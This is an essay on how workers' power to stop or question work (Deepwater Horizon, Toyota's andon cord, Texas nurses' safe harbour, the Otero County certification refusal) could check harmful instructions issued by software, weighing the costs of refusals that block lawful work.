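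Authority to stop work also doesn't help if nobody recognises the danger. BP and Transocean, the owner of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, both had stop-work policies in April 2010. When a pressure test on the well gave abnormal results, the people on the rig accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on. The blowout that followed killed eleven workers.

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports on three months of fieldwork at a water company, during which a researcher rode along with six repair crews. The crews often stopped work, usually by handing the job to another crew, and did not see this as dramatic. They found it easy to stop when they could present stopping as the best way to get the job done. Safety procedures sometimes made them consider stopping but rarely led them to do so, because the next crew would probably face the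 same problem.

The study is small, and it counts any job a crew considered leaving unfinished as a stop-work decision, so many of these stops weren't refusals. But it does show that reassignment can be useful, such as when a plumber working alone leaves a deep pipe to a crew with an excavator.

Havinga and colleagues conclude that companies could better support crews in stopping work by giving them other ways to finish the job that they can arrange themselves. This is good advice for repairing a burst pipe, but it is less useful when the purpose of an instruction is harmful, because a better way to carry it out would still serve that purpose.

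A policy can also expose workers to blame by turning their right to refuse into a duty. The United Steelworkers object to company rules that require workers to stop unsafe work, because after an accident managers can blame the people who didn't stop. An employer that relied on its staff to catch misaligned directives could likewise blame them for missing one, even if they had seen only part of the plan.

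### Toyota's andon cord

Workers at Toyota have used their power to raise an alarm much more freely. Each worker on the assembly line can reach a cord or, now often, a button. Using it calls a team leader and lights up a board, called an "andon" after the Japanese word for a lantern, that shows where the problem is. The line stops only if the leader hasn't dealt with the problem by the time the car reaches a fixed point.

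Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case study of the Toyota plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, reports that the average worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and that one of those pulls typically stopped the line. A group of 20 would therefore raise about 240 alarms and cause about 20 stops per shift. In *Toyota Kata* (2009), Mike Rother describes a plant where the number of pulls fell from about 1,000 per shift to 700. The plant's president treated this as a bad sign, because workers might have stopped reporting problems.

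Toyota can tolerate so many alarms because each one takes up little working time. In the earlier calculation, ten-minute checks that each idled 20 people used nearly 700 hours of labour for each harmful task stopped. If one team leader could do each check in a minute while everyone else kept working, the figure would be about three and a half hours.

But a team leader who can spot a badly fitted door probably can't tell why software assigned someone to move a drum to another building. Whoever answers the alarm needs a way to find out what the task is for without relying on the software that assigned it. Couriers also have no team leader nearby, so a delivery platform with an andon cord would need to employ enough people to answer within minutes. This is probably why the idea appeals more to factories.

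### Safe harbour for nurses in Texas

Stopping work isn't always the safest choice. If a nurse leaves a ward because she has too many patients, they may be left with no nurse at all. Texas law therefore has a safe harbour procedure, which protects nurses who object to an assignment and ask for a review of it.

Suppose a staffing program assigns a nurse nine patients when she believes she can safely look after five. Before she starts, she tells her supervisor in writing that she is invoking safe harbour. She then usually works the shift. A committee of mostly nurses then decides, normally within 14 days, whether the assignment conflicted with her duty to her patients. In the meantime, the hospital can't punish her for invoking safe harbour, and the state nursing board can't discipline her for accepting the assignment. She can refuse outright only in narrower cases, for instance if she lacks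 the basic skills and would expose patients to an unjustifiable risk of harm.

Safe harbour makes it much less risky for the nurse to object, but it doesn't stop the assignment. A committee that meets ten days later can't help the patients on the ward tonight. The committee might notice, however, that the program overloads the same ward every Friday, which no single nurse could prove. The procedure is therefore better suited to catching software that repeatedly does moderate harm than to stopping a single catastrophic instruction.

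There is little evidence on whether nurses use it. They file their requests with their employer, not the state board, so the requests are hard to count. The committee belongs to the hospital whose staffing is in question, so a nurse could reasonably doubt that it will criticise the hospital's software.

### Refusals that block good work

A power to stop harmful work also lets people stop work that is lawful or beneficial. In June 2022, the three commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify the results of a primary election because they distrusted the vote-counting machines, though they had no evidence of a specific fault. The state's supreme court ordered them to certify, and two of the three then voted to do so.

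The commissioners' refusal fits the many-hands argument, because they were officials who wouldn't cooperate with what they believed was an abuse carried out by machine. This is uncomfortable for the argument because they were wrong. Drivers who turn away passengers with service dogs are also refusing to follow their instructions.

A small minority can do a lot of damage if each of its members has a veto. Suppose 20 workers handle a shipment of vaccines in turn, and 5% of the workforce believes a false rumour that the vaccines are poisoned. If anyone who believes the rumour would halt the shipment, it has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of getting through.

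Stopping a task partway can itself cause harm. Anthropic compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand if she has concerns rather than stop in the middle. A driver carrying medicine or an operator running a chemical process should likewise refuse before starting.

The best answer to this worry is to let a worker pause a task long enough for a review, but not cancel it. If the reviewer approved the task, the worker could still decline to do it herself, but a person answerable for the decision would decide whether others should do it. The Otero case ended in roughly this way, with a court that could hear both sides and overrule the commissioners within days.

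Reviewers need a way to tell an illegitimate aim from one that a worker merely dislikes. Anthropic suggests three questions for judging a use of power, which people could use too: whether it came about by a fair process, whether elections, courts or other checks can hold it to account, and whether those involved are acting openly. An election count that candidates can challenge in court does well on all three, while an unexplained instruction to move chemicals at night and tell nobody does badly, even if the worker can't say what harm it would do.

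A review doesn't help if the reviewer shares the harmful aim. It may also not finish before the pause ends, so somebody has to decide in advance what happens then. That should depend on which mistake would be harder to undo. If the vaccines will spoil by evening, the shipment should continue unless the reviewer finds a reason to stop it, while the chemicals should stay where they are until somebody explains why they need to move.
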